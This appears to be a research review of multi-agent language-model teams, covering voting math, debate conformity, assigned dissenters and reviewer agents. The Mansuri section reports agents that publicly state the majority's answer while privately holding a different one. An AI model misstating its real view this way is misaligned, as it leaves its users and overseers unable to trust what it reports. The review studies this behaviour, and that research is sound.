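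Keeping agents apart doesn't make their mistakes independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shared evidence, shared concepts or even a noisy room can push voters in the same direction even if they never speak. For language models, overlapping training data is an obvious common cause, and *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) cites evidence that more accurate models' errors are, if anything, more correlated.

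Adding copies of one model can also lower a team's accuracy, because a model that is usually right overall may be usually wrong on some questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 60% of questions and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. A majority of five copies is right 72.2% of the time. As the number of copies grows, the team gets nearly all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the harder ones wrong, so its accuracy falls toward 60%, below that of a single copy. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that repeated answers from one model to one question, with nothing else changed, are independent draws. They satisfy Condorcet's independence assumption, but on the harder questions they violate his assumption that each vote is more likely to be right than wrong.

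### What diversity adds to an average

When agents estimate a number, the team can average their estimates. Scott Page, whose simulations with Lu Hong favored diverse teams, also popularized a result about averages called the diversity prediction theorem. Page summarizes it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity." If θ is the true value, sᵢ is each agent's estimate and c is the average of the estimates, then

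(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The left side is the squared error of the group's estimate. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the last term, the diversity, measures how far the estimates spread around their own average.

Suppose three agents estimate how many hours a job will take, and the true answer is 100.

| Estimates | Group's estimate | Average error | Diversity | Group error |
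|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80, 110, 140 | 110 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| 50, 110, 170 | 110 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 100 |

The theorem holds for any set of numbers, and it guarantees that the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average. A more diverse group isn't necessarily more accurate, though. In the table, diversity rises from 0 to 2,400 but the group's estimate doesn't improve, because the members' average squared error rises by the same amount. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out more generally that the two quantities come from the same estimates, so changing one usually changes the other. Reducing the members' average error lowers the upper limit on the group's error, but raising diversity alone does not.

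The theorem also compares the group with its average member, not its best one. If the estimates were 100, 110 and 150, the group's average would be 120, and the agent that said 100 would have done better alone. Averaging helps most when the errors fall on both sides of the truth, as with 80 and 120. If three agents all forget to allow for testing time, their estimates will be too low, and so will the average.

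Kim shows that a similar identity holds for questions with right and wrong answers. The average error rate of two models equals the share of questions that both miss plus half the share that exactly one misses. Suppose two models each miss 30 questions out of 100. If they miss the same 30, they never disagree in the sense that one is right and the other wrong. If they have only 10 misses in common, they disagree on 40 questions, and someone who could tell which model to trust would get 90 right. But a model that misses 10 questions also disagrees on 40 with a model that misses those 10 and 40 others, and there the weaker model adds nothing. Disagreement is a good sign only if the models are about equally accurate, and among the 30 language models in Kim's audit, several common measures of diversity mostly tracked accuracy.

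### What a divided vote means

Even an ideal team often disagrees. The possible votes for the five independent agents, each right 70% of the time, are as follows.

| Vote | How often it happens | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 38.9% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 44.1% | 70.0% |

The closest vote is the most common, even though nothing has gone wrong with the team. Larger teams look divided even more often, so someone who takes every split as a sign of failure will distrust many good answers. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. If advisers are less than 80% accurate, a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the team grows. At 70% accuracy, this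 happens at 14 advisers.

The margin still matters. A 3-to-2 vote in the table is no stronger evidence than a single agent's opinion, so it makes sense to check the winning answer further.

Unanimity is harder to interpret, because agents can agree by each judging well or by all repeating the same judgment. If the five agents give a common answer on half the questions, as in the earlier example, they are unanimous 58.5% of the time, compared with 17.1% for independent agents, and their unanimous answers are right 74% of the time, compared with 98.6%. Sasahara and colleagues therefore suggest comparing how often a real panel splits with how often a panel of independent agents would. Agents also agree on easy questions, so the comparison has to allow for difficulty and for differences in accuracy. If the real panel still splits less often than expected, that suggests the agents' errors are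 linked.

Debate can destroy the information in a panel's disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), panels of seven AI judges were unanimous on only 25% of cases when they voted separately. After one round in which each judge read the other six verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning, the disagreement nearly disappeared. Most of the change had little to do with good arguments. Random verdicts with stock justifications reproduced 69% of the rise in unanimity, and the peers' real verdicts without any reasoning reproduced 91.5%. Asking each judge to take a second look without seeing any peer responses reproduced 79.6%, so conformity is only part of the explanation.

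### Why debate settles on the majority's answer

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu (2024) describe mathematically how reading other answers changes a model's reply. They assume that a model infers an underlying idea from a question, which they call a latent concept, and then answers from that idea. When the model also reads its peers' answers, each answer multiplies the weight of every possible idea by how well that idea fits the answer.

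Suppose an agent's reading of the question favors the correct idea over a wrong one by 4 to 1, and each wrong answer from a peer fits the wrong idea three times as well as the correct one. One wrong answer changes the odds to 4 to 3, and the agent is still more likely to answer correctly. Two change them to 4 to 9, and it favors the wrong idea. Five change them to 4 to 243, and the agent's reading of the question has little effect on its answer. Multiplying the odds this way makes sense if each peer reached its answer independently. If the peers are copies of one model that made one mistake, the agent counts that mistake several times.

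Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar answers grows, an agent's next reply comes to depend only on the idea behind those answers. They also prove that in a very large team of identical agents, another round of debate almost never changes the leading idea. Sometimes that idea is a shared misconception, a wrong idea that several agents find a better explanation than the right one for most questions that really come from the right one. The debate's expected accuracy then falls as more agents share the misconception. These proofs assume that a peer's answer affects a reply only through the idea the agent infers from it, and the results for large numbers of answers or agents don't show how quickly a team of five would settle on an idea.

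Estornell and Liu showed an agent 11 replies and varied how many of them gave a particular answer. The four models tested became more likely to repeat that answer as more replies gave it. Showing the agent only the five most dissimilar replies weakened the effect. The models were GPT-3.5 and three small open-weight models, all far weaker than current ones.

Settling on the majority's answer does no harm when the majority is right, and debate beat a single agent in nearly all of the tests. On arithmetic problems, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88% after debating, compared with 53% for a single copy. But the tests didn't compare debate with a majority vote, so taking the most common first-round answer might have produced much of the same gain.

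### When a correct minority can win

Debate can do something that a vote can't if it rescues a team whose majority starts out wrong. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a model of when this happens. Each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement, and each of these is either right or wrong. In every round, the agent reads what the others last stated. If most of them agree with its private answer, it states that answer. If most disagree, it does one of two things:

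- With probability c, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer instead of its own. It then adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalization rate.
- Otherwise it states its own answer.

An agent that states its own answer may also reconsider it, with probability ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with the agent. Reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability r. The net correction rate, γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1), is the rate at which reconsidering corrects wrong answers minus the rate at which it makes right answers wrong.

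Now take a large team in which nearly everyone is wrong, and let Z be the small share of agents that are privately right. Each of them faces a majority that disagrees. Three flows change Z:

- A share cZ of the team is right but withholds its answer, and a fraction a of these agents adopt the wrong answer. The loss is caZ.
- A share (1 − c)Z is right and speaks up. Everyone they can see disagrees, so they reconsider with probability ρ and end up wrong with probability 1 − r. The loss is (1 − c)ρ(1 − r)Z.
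- The wrong agents see a share (1 − c)Z of right statements, so they reconsider with probability ρ(1 − c)Z and end up right with probability r. The gain is (1 − c)ρrZ.

Adding these up gives the share of right agents in the next round:

Z × [1 − ca + (1 − c)γ]

The gain actually arrives a round late, because agents read the previous round's statements, but this doesn't move the threshold. The correct minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that c must be below

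c* = γ / (γ + a)

Mansuri and colleagues illustrate the model with a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, which gives γ = 0.6 and a threshold c* = 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. Under the formula, if agents withhold 40% of the time, the correct minority grows by a factor of 1.16 each round, and the team can recover. If they withhold 70% of the time, the minority shrinks to 0.83 of its size each round, and the right answer dies out. A team above the threshold can end up right only if enough of its agents were right at the start.

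In the formula, if agents never adopt the answers they state insincerely, a is 0 and c* is 1, so the team can recover at any level of withholding short of complete silence. But if reconsidering is no better than chance, γ is 0 and the team can't recover even with complete candor. Candor also can't help if every agent is privately wrong in the same way. Then Z is 0, nobody has any dissent to voice, and in this model the team stays wrong forever. The threshold therefore determines whether a team can overcome conformity only when at least one agent is right.

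Mansuri and colleagues analyze the choice between two answers, which is the hardest case for a correct minority because all the wrong agents give the same answer. When wrong agents are split among several answers, the right one can more easily become the most common. The threshold also exists only when each agent sees several others. If an agent sees only one other, that agent's statement counts as the majority, so one correct statement can be enough to win it over.

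### Tests of the threshold

To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues gave teams of five agents a hidden-profile task like the hiring exercise that Schulz-Hardt used with people. All findings counted equally, and the stronger of two candidates had more in total. Every agent read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents' private notes added one for the weaker and two for the stronger, so the weaker candidate still led four to three. An informed agent's notes added one for the weaker and four for the stronger, which put the stronger ahead five to four. Each team had zero to three informed agents.

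The team then talked for three rounds. In each round, an agent made a public recommendation and could share one private note. The researchers also asked the agent separately for its private answer, promising that no one else would see it. They tested nine language models, using the same model for every agent in a team, under three conditions. In one, they told agents to give their honest answer even if they were alone, in another they added no instruction, and in the third they told agents that the team valued cohesion and would judge them on it.

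Agents withheld more as the pressure to agree increased. Across models and instructions, the further withholding rose above c*, the less discussion improved on the initial majority vote. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench, an independent set of hidden-profile problems, and on a set of medical diagnoses. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue ruled out one option and so gave its holder a clear reason to object.

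That pattern is only a correlation, so the researchers recorded their predictions and then set the withholding rate themselves for four models. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When they replaced every public answer with the agent's private one, the gain rose only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public as in private, so they were suppressing little dissent. This is good evidence that forced agreement is harmful, but weaker evidence that telling newer models to be candid will improve their teams.

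Turning off the models' reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers, raised net correction and the gain from discussion in all six models tested this way, although one of them could only be set to low reasoning. Withholding did not change consistently, and internalization fell or stayed the same. With reasoning on, agents more often adopted the majority's answer privately, and they tended to share notes that supported the answer they already had. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, shared the decisive notes more often and gained more from discussion, even though it made worse use of what the team shared.

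This does not necessarily contradict Soffer and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning halved conformity, because they measured one reply to scripted peers, while these agents had to exchange evidence over several rounds. A model that resists a bare wrong answer can still be bad at telling its teammates about facts that count against its own view.

Some of the agents the study counted as withholding may have changed their minds. For the reasoning models, in most of the rounds counted as withholding, the agent's new private answer and the shared notes it could see both favored the majority's choice. Following those notes could be reasonable even if it led to the wrong candidate, because the notes that would have supported a different choice were still private.

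It's also unclear how much of the correction came from dissent. When the transcripts were replayed with the dissent shuffled, reconsideration increased in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings. So γ measures how often agents moved toward the right answer on balance, whether or not dissent was the cause.

The model also underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong initial majority. On questions that required facts from several documents, the estimated net correction was negative in every setting. This made c* 0, so the model predicted no recovery, but discussion still helped. Across the tasks, these unexpected recoveries happened when private evidence reached the rest of the team.

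## Does assigning an agent to disagree improve the team's answer?

When all of a team's agents make the same mistake, none of them will object, so a developer can instruct one to disagree. Such instructions reliably change how the team talks but improve its answers less reliably. The best results come from questions that the team would usually have gotten wrong.

### How to build a dissenting agent

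A dissenting agent usually runs on the same model as its teammates and differs only in its role prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the task. The prompt can tell the agent to oppose whatever the others say, even when they are right, or only to put accuracy before agreement, which leaves it free to agree.

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had two agents argue in front of a judge agent and varied how much opposition the prompt demanded. The prompts ranged from requiring the two sides to agree on every point to requiring them to disagree on every point, and moderate opposition worked best. The default prompt told the debaters that they need not fully agree, because the aim was to find the correct answer. On a set of arithmetic problems, the debate generated 2.46 times as much text as a single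 step-by-step answer. Alex Kim, Keonwoo Kim and Sangwon Yoon (2024) used a devil's advocate in DEBATE, a system for evaluating text, to challenge another agent's first assessment.

The developer also has to decide when the dissenter speaks. Suppose a team would get 75 questions out of 100 right on its own, and a permanent contrarian objects to every answer. If the contrarian talks the team out of 4% of its right answers, the team loses three, so the contrarian must get it to correct three of the 25 wrong answers, or 12%, to break even. On harder questions, where the team is right only a third of the time, the contrarian can break even by fixing wrong answers at half the rate at which it spoils right ones.

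A dissenter that steps in only when the other agents agree early avoids needless arguments, but early agreement is often a sign that the answer is right. So the dissenter needs a better reason to object than the agreement itself, such as the others giving little justification for their answer or overlooking an option.

If the team decides by vote, a contrarian's own vote can't overturn a clear majority. It also makes the tally an unreliable measure of the team's doubt, because the contrarian was told to disagree. The contrarian can change the outcome only by persuading its teammates or a separate judge. Its success may depend on whether it sees the whole discussion or only the final answer, and on whether the others know about its instructions.

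### A dissenter for medical teams

*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Catfish Agent, an elaborate dissenter that intervenes selectively. The name comes from a story in which a catfish keeps a tank of sardines alive by making them move. The agent is meant to prevent "silent agreement," in which medical agents settle on a diagnosis without discussing it. This happened on 61% to 89% of hard questions in two earlier multi-agent systems.

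A moderator agent grades each case as basic, intermediate or advanced. In a basic case, the moderator writes a diagnosis, the Catfish Agent comments if it finds a real fault, and the moderator decides. In an intermediate case, the moderator recruits several specialists, who each write a diagnosis before seeing the others'. The Catfish Agent also has a specialty but does not write an initial diagnosis. It reads the discussion turn by turn and looks for contradictions, weak justifications and overlooked diagnoses. The faster and less critically the others agree, the more forcefully it objects. The discussion ends if two objections in a row provoke no real disagreement, or after a fixed number of rounds. The moderator then makes the final decision. In advanced cases, several teams work in sequence, and the Catfish Agent can move between them and choose its own specialty.

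In one basic case, a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant had chest pain and shortness of breath. The moderator suspected a blood clot in the lung and chose a CT scan of the arteries. The Catfish Agent objected that the scan could expose the fetus to harmful radiation and suggested a different scan with a lower dose. The moderator switched to that scan, which was the benchmark's answer. The question had mentioned the pregnancy from the start, so the Catfish Agent helped by making the moderator use a fact it already had. In another basic case, the Catfish Agent proposed alternatives, but the moderator kept its wrong answer.

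Wang and colleagues tested five versions of the design on a hard subset of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to see which parts mattered. Every agent used GPT-4o.

| Catfish Agent's place | Accuracy | Intermediate cases with no discussion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| With the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| In the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
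| Both, with an adjustable tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

A gain of 14 points is large, but the conditions suited a dissenter. The benchmark's designers had chosen questions that models find hard, and the team without a Catfish Agent got 64% of them wrong, so an agent that challenges the consensus there will usually be challenging a mistake. The numbers of intermediate cases are also small, and they vary because the moderator regraded the cases for each version. Across nine medical datasets and two models, the full system was the best or tied for the best in 12 of 18 comparisons with other methods. On hard questions from the general exam MMLU, however, it scored 28.8% with GPT-4o, compared with 34.2% for a method in which one model revises its own answer.

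The experiment also can't separate the effect of dissent from the effect of reconsidering an answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam. When the copies disagreed on a question, the researchers asked each one to reconsider without showing it any other answer. The copies changed 37% of their answers. Of these changes, 727 corrected a wrong answer, 452 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. An objection from the Catfish Agent also makes its teammates reconsider, so a prompt to check the answer again might provide some of the same benefit. Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

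### Mixing agreeable and independent agents

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) varied how agreeable all the agents were instead of adding one dissenter. It used eight role prompts. The most agreeable, the peacemaker, tells an agent to please the others even if accuracy suffers. The least agreeable, the troublemaker, tells it to put accuracy and honesty first even if it must disagree, but doesn't order it to oppose anyone. Pairs of agents, both running on Qwen3-32B, both on Llama 3.3 70B, or one on each, then debated for five rounds. Their scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, were as follows.

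| Pair | No role prompts | Worst combination | Best combination | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% | 85.5% |

Peacemakers lowered scores, and the worst combinations were usually those that paired two highly agreeable agents. But the best combination beat plain debate by only 0.3 points for two copies of Qwen and 1.1 points for the mixed pair, and neither pair did as well as Qwen alone. These gains may be partly luck, since Yao and colleagues picked the best of 45 or 81 combinations using the same questions they scored them on. The choice of prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations for the mixed pair were 5.9 points apart.

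Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers and troublemakers, so that agents disagree but can still be persuaded. Their results only partly support this. On CommonsenseQA, the best three-agent team had one peacemaker and two troublemakers, but the pair of different models did best when both were troublemakers. Their suggestion to limit debate to two or three rounds has firmer support, because agents deferred least in the first round and became less willing to defend correct answers as the debate continued. Making the judge more or less agreeable barely changed the results.

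### When only the talk changes

An agent can voice agreement or disagreement without changing its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) separately measured what agents said and what they chose. Committees of two or three recent models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some committees used three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Each member first answered alone. On each later turn, it replied to one other member, rated how much it agreed with that member's message and restated its own choice. The others saw only the reply.

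At each turn, Qian gave members a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a neutral instruction, or a hostile instruction to test each position and agree only for a substantive reason. Across the committees, members strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. A separate model, given the replies but not the instructions, mostly confirmed these ratings. Yet in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, a member's final choice was the same as its first.

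In one exchange, Inkling and Terra both completely rejected the claim about university education. Terra, which had been instructed to be hostile, agreed with Inkling's conclusion but disputed two of its reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and kept its choice. Such criticism is useful and might improve a written report, but it would not change a vote.

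The mixed committees argued more than the others but changed their choices about as rarely. Under hostile instructions, their two-member debates produced qualified disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model.

Qian then privately instructed one member of a mixed pair to oppose the central conclusion of its partner's last message, so the partner did not know the objection was assigned. Partners responded with qualified disagreement in 76.0% of cases, compared with 25.7% in the ordinary debates, but changed their choice in only 7.7%, compared with 6.4%. However, Qwen's endorsement of its own earlier reasoning fell from 6.76 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, more than twice the drop in the ordinary debate.

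Qian's experiment used survey questions, which have no right answer, so keeping one's choice isn't a failure, and the experiment can't show whether assigned dissent makes answers more accurate. It also doesn't show that recent models have stopped conforming, because its members replied to one peer at a time, while Hussain and Nielbo's models each faced four peers who agreed on a wrong answer. Qian's results do show that the amount of argument in a transcript can't be used as evidence that the team is reconsidering its answer.

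### Telling agents to think for themselves

A milder approach is to warn agents against following the group. Hao and colleagues tested this on the MMLU-Pro questions where their five copies of GPT-4o disagreed. They first took agents that had kept their answer when asked to reconsider alone, and showed them the other agents' answers without any reasoning. The agents switched to a peer's answer in 960 of 3,277 cases (29.3%). These switches corrected 349 wrong answers, made 295 right answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316 cases. Following the group therefore helped slightly more often than it hurt, so an instruction that simply stopped it would have had little benefit.

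The researchers trained a statistical model to predict which agents were likely to switch answers, using only information available before the agents saw each other's answers. They then gave the 20% of agents most likely to switch a prompt that encouraged independence. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, and switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1 points. Accuracy in this group fell by 0.8 points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 3.5 to a gain of 2.0, so there was no detectable effect.

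Using the answer key produced very different results. Among agents that had started with the right answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, the prompt raised the accuracy of the most at-risk fifth by 14.6 points. A team at work has no answer key, and without one the prompt makes wrong agents as stubborn as right ones.

### How often a team gives up a wrong majority

An assigned dissenter is useful when it overturns a wrong consensus. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) measured how often debate does this without an assigned dissenter. Teams of agents had to work out which characters in a logic puzzle always lied, which always told the truth and which might do either. The agents discussed one character at a time and could then revise their answers.

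When the majority was right at the start of a round, its members were still right at the end more than 97% of the time. When most of the team was wrong, agents in the majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.6%. These corrections still contributed more to the final score than any other kind of change, and their contribution grew with the size of the puzzle. This is partly because an agent that leaves a wrong majority may decide the team's answer, while one that joins a correct majority hardly affects it.

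Early disagreement was also associated with better results. Other things being equal, teams whose first answers had no clear majority ended up identifying about 8.5 percentage points more of the characters correctly. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in people, whose disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. The result for agents is a correlation, though, and those agents really disagreed. Prompting an agent to be contrarian would produce the appearance of a split without the different lines of reasoning behind it.

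Even a dissenter that is always right would often fail to correct its team. Hao and colleagues used the answer key to construct panels of four peer answers and varied how many were correct. The GPT-4o agents reading them were right 5.6% of the time when no peer answer was correct, 14.0% when one was correct and the other three formed a wrong majority, 61.2% when two were correct, and 89.2% when three were. Adding one correct answer therefore corrected about one case in twelve, and an assigned dissenter that has to guess where the mistake lies should do worse. These agents had only one round, so a longer argument might have achieved more. A lone dissenter may also do better on logic puzzles, because teammates can check its argument against the clues instead of counting votes.

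### Can anyone recognize a correct dissenter?

If most teammates won't follow a correct dissenter, a judge could overrule the majority. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Minority Sentinel* with teams of three agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents were prompted to act as a rigorous auditor, a balanced analyst and an intuitive challenger. The teams answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds of debate, 686 questions ended in a 2-to-1 split, and the lone dissenter was right in 175 of them (25.5%). The table compares four ways to settle the splits.

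| Rule | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the majority's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the dissenter's answer | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Classifier trained on debate records | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

As a judge, GPT-4o did worse than a simple vote. He et al. suspect that it shares the blind spots of the agents it judged. Their classifier, a small program trained on past debates, uses 22 features of the debate record to estimate whether the dissenter was right, without trying to answer the question itself. The most useful features were how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether members of the majority had switched sides without giving a real reason. Eight of the features come from GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, but the classifier kept most of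 its advantage without them.

The classifier's gain is modest and depends on having examples with known answers. He and colleagues used labeled data to set a separate confidence threshold for each benchmark, and some benchmarks supplied very few splits. With one fixed threshold for all six, the best gain was 1.1 points. The classifier was most useful on grade-school math, where all 11 of its reversals were correct, presumably because a debate record shows clearly when one agent has pointed out another's arithmetic mistake. On commonsense questions, three of its reversals were correct and two were wrong.

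Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, explains why a larger gain is hard to get. If an agent changes its answer after reading its peers' answers, the change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. A filter that blocks harmful changes and allows helpful ones must therefore determine whether the first answer was right, which is the original problem. In one of Hu's examples of a harmful change, a model correctly says that heat flows from a hand to an ice cube, then reverses itself because three peers say the opposite.

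The filter can still use imperfect signs, such as the model's stated confidence or its internal activity. Hu tested each sign by how often it ranked a right first answer above a wrong one. The best signs did so 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with 50% for chance. A filter based on confidence could catch about 95% of the harmful changes, but only by blocking most of the helpful ones too. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for changing its answer did no better than chance. Hu also altered the models' internal activity to make them rely more or less on their own answers. Over the practical range, this changed how often they switched but not the balance of good and bad switches.

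The classifier that He and colleagues trained is consistent with these findings. It scores 74% on the same measure, so it can't sort all the dissenters correctly, but it can produce a small gain by reversing only the 48 splits it is most confident about. Hu's limit applies to signals the team already has, and a dissenter can add a new one by solving the problem again from scratch, running a calculation or looking something up. The percentages may differ for stronger models in a full debate, because Hu's peers gave only their answers and sometimes their confidence, without arguments, and the models were open-weight with at most 72 billion parameters.

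### Assigned and authentic dissent

If the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments failed only because people knew they were playing a role, an artificial devil's advocate should be as effective as a sincere dissenter when its assignment is hidden. Qian hid the assignment, and the objections still changed few opinions. This is a weak test because it measured changes of opinion on survey questions rather than improvements in the answers, but it does not support the idea that hiding the assignment is enough.

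When an agent disagrees without being told to, its reasoning has led it to a different answer, which is some evidence about which answer is right. Lone dissenters in the teams studied by He and colleagues were right about a quarter of the time. When an agent is assigned to disagree, its disagreement provides no such evidence, because it would have disagreed with any answer. And if the team has picked a wrong answer to a question with ten options, the dissenter still has to find the right one among the other nine.

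Assigned dissent can still help by making a team reconsider information it already has. This happened in the pregnant patient's case and in the groups of people who hired a better pilot because disagreement made them bring up more facts. The procedure probably matters too. Wang and colleagues' system requires team members to answer the Catfish Agent's challenge in advanced cases, much as the management version of devil's advocacy makes a group answer the critique and revise its plan. Partners in Qian's study, by contrast, could concede a point and keep their choice. Qian concludes that developers should give agents different information or tools instead of relying on differences in behavior, but did not test this.

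Dissent may do more to protect a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In Asch's experiments, people resisted a wrong majority much better when even one other person broke with it. Hu found that models similarly abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers were divided. The same study found that a correct minority lost to the majority 71% to 100% of the time, though on only 5 to 21 questions per test. So a dissenter might keep a teammate from giving up a correct answer even without a good argument, because any disagreement would break the unanimity. But a dissenter would presumably also make it easier for a wrong agent to hold out against a majority that is right.

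## Do reviewer agents catch mistakes that the author agent missed?

In a review, unlike a debate, one agent finishes the work before a reviewer agent looks for faults in it. The author therefore can't conform to the reviewer's opinion while working. But the reviewer reads the finished work before forming its own view, so it may accept the author's reasoning too easily.

A reviewer can return a verdict, a list of faults or a corrected version. Developers can also vary:

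- the context, since the reviewer can continue the conversation in which the author did the work or start a fresh one
- the information, which may be only the finished work or may include the original request, the author's explanation and the surrounding project
- the model, which may be the author's or a different one
- the reviewer's skill at the task, which may be lower or higher than the author's
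- the tools, since some reviewers can only read while others can run tests or look up sources

Changing the model usually changes the skill too, which makes many of the results hard to interpret.

### Counting fixes and regressions

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems released after the models' training data ended. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ran in the coding agent Codex. One model wrote a program. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, without running any code, and output either the original program or a revised version. Hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. A fix is a problem on which the draft failed and the reviewed version passed, and a regression is the reverse.

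| Writer | Reviewer | Fixes | Regressions | Problems solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | – | – | 83 | 71.6% |
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 | 104 | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 | 98 | 84.5% |
| Claude | None | – | – | 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 | 96 | 82.8% |

Codex alone solved 83 problems. Claude's review raised the total to 104 by fixing 26 wrong answers and breaking 5 correct ones. Claude alone solved 106, and Codex's review lowered that to 96 by fixing 3 and breaking 13. Both changes were statistically significant, as was the gain when Codex reviewed its own drafts.

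In the last two rows, Claude and Codex each fixed three of Claude's drafts, but Claude broke three working programs while Codex broke 13. Counting only fixes would miss that difference.

Like a permanent contrarian, a reviewer can do less good and more harm when most answers are already right. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, f the chance that the reviewer fixes a wrong draft and b the chance that it breaks a right one. The pass rate then changes by

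(1 − p)f − pb

When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, it fixed 26 of the 33 wrong ones (79%) and broke 5 of the 83 right ones (6%), which raised the pass rate by 18 points. If 91.4% of the drafts had been right, the same fix and break rates would have raised it by only about one point. To break even on drafts that good, a reviewer must be more than ten times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to break a right one. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it was only about 2.4 times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to break a right one.

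Xiang and colleagues also read some of the changes. When a review helped, the reviewer had tended to fix one detail and keep the rest. In one case, Claude only had to remove formatting marks that had kept the testing program from reading Codex's answer. When a review did harm, the reviewer had tended to rewrite the program. Codex, for example, took a working program that kept numbers in a sorted list and replaced it with a different design, which failed the hidden tests. The researchers didn't count how often each kind of change happened, so this pattern is only an impression.

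The instructions may have encouraged rewriting. They asked the reviewer to find bugs and inefficiencies and always required a final program, but did not ask it to decide separately whether to change anything. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) describes a similar tendency to overcorrect when models judge, without running tests, whether code meets its requirements, and links it to prompts that ask for explanations and fixes.

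Even the most successful review, with Claude reviewing Codex's drafts, solved fewer problems (104) than Claude did alone (106) and cost about twice as much. It was worthwhile only if Codex had to write the draft.

### Starting a fresh session

Many developers ask the agent that did the work to check it in the same conversation. One reason to avoid this is that models rate the same code as more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn than when a user presents it in a new conversation (Khullar, Hopkins et al., *Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026). A reviewer in a new conversation also doesn't see the reasoning that led to the mistake.

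*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 short programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. In one condition, Song gave only the finished text to a new session of the same model and asked it to check facts, consistency, fitness for use, clarity and completeness. In the other conditions, the reviewer had more to read. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched planted errors.

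| Review by the same model | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session | Whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session | Original request and finished work | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | Whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session was significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single self-review. So if a developer is going to run another review, a new session seems better.

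An earlier version of the study reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that in one run of the single self-review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody could confirm that a model had produced them, so Song excluded the run, and two of the three advantages were no longer significant. The fresh session had ranked first in only one of its three runs.

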